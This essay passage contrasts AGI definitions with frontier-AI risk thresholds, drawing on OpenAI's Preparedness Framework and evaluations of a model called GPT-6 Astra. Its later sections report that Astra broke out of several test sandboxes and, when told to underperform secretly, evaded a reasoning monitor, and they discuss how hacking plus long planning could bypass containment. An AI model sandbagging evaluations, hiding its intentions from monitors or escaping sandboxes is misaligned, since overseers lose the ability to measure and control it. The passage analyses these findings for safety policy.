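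The weaknesses he found were in judgment. The research paper ran to 182 pages because Fable added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. A website on poetry was accurate but joyless. Fable fixed it within minutes once he complained, but had not identified the problem itself. Burnell and colleagues would probably count that as weak metacognition.

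## Risk thresholds that need only one strong ability

To decide when a system is dangerous, AI developers list a few hazardous abilities and set a threshold for each. They take precautions as soon as a system crosses any one threshold, however weak it is at everything else. This is the opposite of a minimum-profile rule for AGI, which a system can fail because of one weakness. A model whose weak judgment keeps it from counting as AGI may still be able to break into computers.

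Let $d_j$ be a system's score on dangerous ability $j$, and $r_j$ the threshold at which precautions begin. The two rules then compare as follows:

| | Claim of generality | Risk alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | $s_i \ge t_i$ for every ability $i$ | $d_j \ge r_j$ for at least one ability $j$ |
| Score that matters most | The weakest | The strongest |
| If a test is missing | Nobody can grant the label | Nobody can rule out an alarm |
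| Effect of noise over many tests | Some qualified systems fail | Some harmless systems set off the alarm |

If a harmless system has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one. That rate is easier to accept for a risk threshold than for a label such as "full AGI", because a missed danger could kill people.

### OpenAI's three categories

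OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas to prevent "severe harm", meaning the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
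| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits significant flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman AI researcher or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

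A High rating in any area requires security controls, and in the first two areas it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

### Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI began taking precautions for GPT-6 Astra before it was sure they were needed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, the first time the company had given it to any model. Being unable to rule out a dangerous capability is enough to justify precautions, but the same uncertainty about general ability would not justify a claim of AGI.

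OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Some of that score may have come from memory, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra found and used two that nobody had reported.

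The most direct evidence comes from two trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. In the first, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

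Irregular, an outside security company, found weaker evidence. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and none of its successful attacks was on a fully hardened target.

One browser and one operating system are weak evidence for "many" hardened systems, and a rule that required every test to support the rating would have prevented it. The rating is still reasonable as a warning. A model that can break into a hardened browser without help can probably break into other programs, and waiting for proof would have meant developing the model for longer with weaker protection.

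OpenAI also rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, because it passed the company's guideline scores on three of four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. On one 60-question test, Astra scored 63% against a guideline of 80%, but it refused to answer many questions. As a precaution, OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%, whereas an AGI test would give no credit for them.

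In AI self-improvement, the original Astra stayed below High. GPT-6.2 Astra, which did reach High, was also Critical in cybersecurity, Zvi reports.

If a rating below High counts as 0, High as 1 and Critical as 2, the original Astra's average over the three areas is 1, or High. Under an averaging rule, OpenAI would therefore not have needed safeguards during development.

The framework is weaker on what should happen after a model reaches a threshold. In 2025 it required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the company for not yet having worked out what those would be. In 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It encrypted copies of the model, monitored its reasoning and actions, and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.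 It released Astra two days after confirming the rating. OpenAI sets the thresholds, rates its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, although outside companies do some of the testing.

### One profile, two verdicts

A system can fail the test for AGI and still cross a risk threshold. In this invented example, System G does so, while System H passes the test without crossing a risk threshold.

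| Ability | Needed for full AGI | Alarm threshold | System G | System H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | None | 95 | 70 |
| Vision | 60 | None | 80 | 70 |
| Long-term memory | 60 | None | 5 | 70 |
| Hacking | Not required | 80 | 92 | 50 |
| Virology | Not required | 80 | 55 | 50 |
| **Verdict** | | | **Not full AGI; alarm** | **Full AGI; no alarm** |

Giving System G a better memory would qualify it as AGI but wouldn't make it any less dangerous. A real specialized model can also reach a risk threshold. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released a model in November 2026 built to find and exploit security flaws. That model would be rated Critical even if it could do nothing else.

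System H is possible because some definitions of AGI, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out specialist skills. Aguirre's full AGI has to match top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, so it would also be an expert hacker and virologist. Chojecki's AAI-4 has to keep improving itself, which would probably cross OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement. Reaching AGI under these stricter definitions does imply danger, but it comes too late to serve as a warning, because a jagged system could cross a danger threshold years before its last weak ability met the AGI standard.

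### Is an AGI stage any guide to danger?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made this objection in February 2026 while launching the International AI Safety Report at a summit in India. Das, in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, quotes him as calling the idea of AGI reaching human level "meaningless" now. Bengio expected systems that are "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands." The safety report gave the example of an AI agent that identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition. Bengio wanted careful scientific tests of systems' abilities and risks, without waiting for an AGI moment that might never come.

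*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that three abilities should drive policy instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. These are close to OpenAI's three categories. The paper points out that a system could be a national security concern and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. By the same reasoning, it says developers should not publish the weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) of a model with expert-level virology skills, whatever its other weaknesses.

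Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, adds that because AI progress is jagged, a system can meet one definition of AGI years before another. If AI had progressed smoothly, like a child moving through school, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. She argues that the term was useful while every version of AGI was far away. Now, she says, current systems have passed some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so two people can agree that AGI is coming soon and mean completely different things.

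Toner would replace the term "AGI" with specific milestones, each tied to a consequence. For example, fully automated AI research could lead to an explosion in AI's abilities, and AI as adaptable as people could cause massive job losses. But "as adaptable as people" raises the same difficulty as "AGI", since someone still has to decide which people to compare the AI with, on which tasks, and whether one failure is enough to miss the milestone.

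### Should AI aim for balance at all?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, rejects balance across abilities even as a goal for research. It argues that humans are not general, because evolution made them good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognizing objects, and that they can't see their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, who is the best human chess player but is bad at chess by any standard except the human one, since a computer program that beats him isn't hard to write.

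Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and his co-authors answer that people have limited amounts of all three, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They also argue that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no single learning method is best for every problem. Training one model on many tasks can also make it worse at some of them, because the tasks share its limited capacity. They conclude that different AI systems should handle tasks as different as protein folding and doing laundry.

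Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills, not by how many items it passes on a list. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

The argument is convincing about the word "general", but it is weaker against minimum-profile rules. These rules require a system to match people on a fixed list of abilities, so they don't assume people can do everything. They also set thresholds that a system can meet without being the best, so a broad model could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and still reach human level in every ability on the list.

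A single weak ability can also disqualify a system from being SAI. "Any task humans can do" is an "all" rule, applied to learning instead of performance. A system that learns 99 tasks in an hour each but can never learn the hundredth doesn't meet the definition, even though its typical speed is excellent. An evaluator would have to try many different tasks, as with a checklist, to find the one it can't learn.

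Fast learning would also make danger thresholds harder to apply. A system could test below the hacking threshold and then cross it after a week of practice. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this by treating the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do.

### What weak abilities still prevent

A defender of minimum-profile rules can reply that weaknesses matter for safety too, because they limit what a system can do on its own. OpenAI also uses this argument. Its framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" as a possible reason to conclude that a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) can't cause severe harm. In 2025 the company wrote that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked.

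The reply is strongest for dangers that need many abilities at once. One of Toner's milestones is self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else. A system that could do everything except repair a power station would still depend on people. An "all" rule therefore suits this danger, but its list of abilities would have to include the physical skills that most AGI schemes leave out.

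A model's weaknesses offer much less protection against misuse, because a criminal can supply the planning or memory that the model lacks. A single strong ability may therefore be enough. Even when a model acts alone, a weakness offers protection only if the attack requires the missing ability. Astra's attack on the official browser took less than two days, so an inability to remember last month's work would have done little to prevent it. A better harness can also remove a weakness without any change to the model, as Astra's two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest.

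Another reply is that a full profile shows which safeguards still hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mainly on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring during training, and more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls after release. Most of these layers assume that the model can't do certain things, and OpenAI tested several of those assumptions on Astra:

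| Safeguard | Ability that would weaken it | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Breaking out through software flaws | Broke 10 of 22 test targets modeled on internal software; GPT-5.6 Sol broke one |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Hiding intentions from the monitor | When told to underperform secretly, the monitor caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors on one test, against nearly 100% for Sol |
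| Monitoring of reasoning and actions together | Doing a complex task in secret | The monitor always noticed when Astra solved hard mathematics problems during a coding job |

This information is useful because it suggests that OpenAI should trust a monitor less if it can read only the model's reasoning, and that a monitor with access to more can still catch some complex schemes. But an AGI profile would not provide this information, because neither list of ten abilities, from Hendrycks and colleagues or from Burnell and colleagues, includes breaking out of a sandbox or hiding one's reasoning. The reply therefore supports testing more abilities, not using AGI stages to choose safeguards.

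The second result also makes low scores less trustworthy. A model that underperformed on an AGI test would only miss the AGI label, but one that underperformed on a hacking test could avoid being flagged as a risk. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Its framework advises evaluators to find a testing method that overcomes such underperformance, or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

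### Separate labels for generality and risk

The most persuasive reply is that a label for generality need not be a label for risk. Bengio, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt co-wrote the 2025 "Definition of AGI", and Hendrycks and Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their positions are consistent if AGI describes how closely a machine matches the range of human abilities, and separate tests determine when it is dangerous. Describing System G as "not full AGI, Critical in cybersecurity" would then not be misleading.

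This answers the objections of Bengio and *Superintelligence Strategy*, but only if governments don't use the AGI label to trigger safety rules. A law that applied only to full AGI would miss System G and GPT-6 Cyber but cover System H, which may need much less supervision.

The risk label also has gaps, because it covers only the abilities on its list. OpenAI, for example, stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Separate thresholds can miss dangerous combinations too. If each threshold were 80, a system that scored 79 in hacking, virology and AI research would cross none of them, even if it could combine the three. The framework recognizes one such combination, hacking and carrying out long plans, which could let a model bypass the sandboxes and monitors that contain it. Breadth therefore still matters to a safety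 regulator, who could lower the hacking threshold for a model that plans well.

Separate labels are a weaker answer to Toner, because people will still use "AGI" to mean breadth, economic value and danger all at once. A headline that a model is "not yet AGI" may reassure readers who never see its cybersecurity rating.
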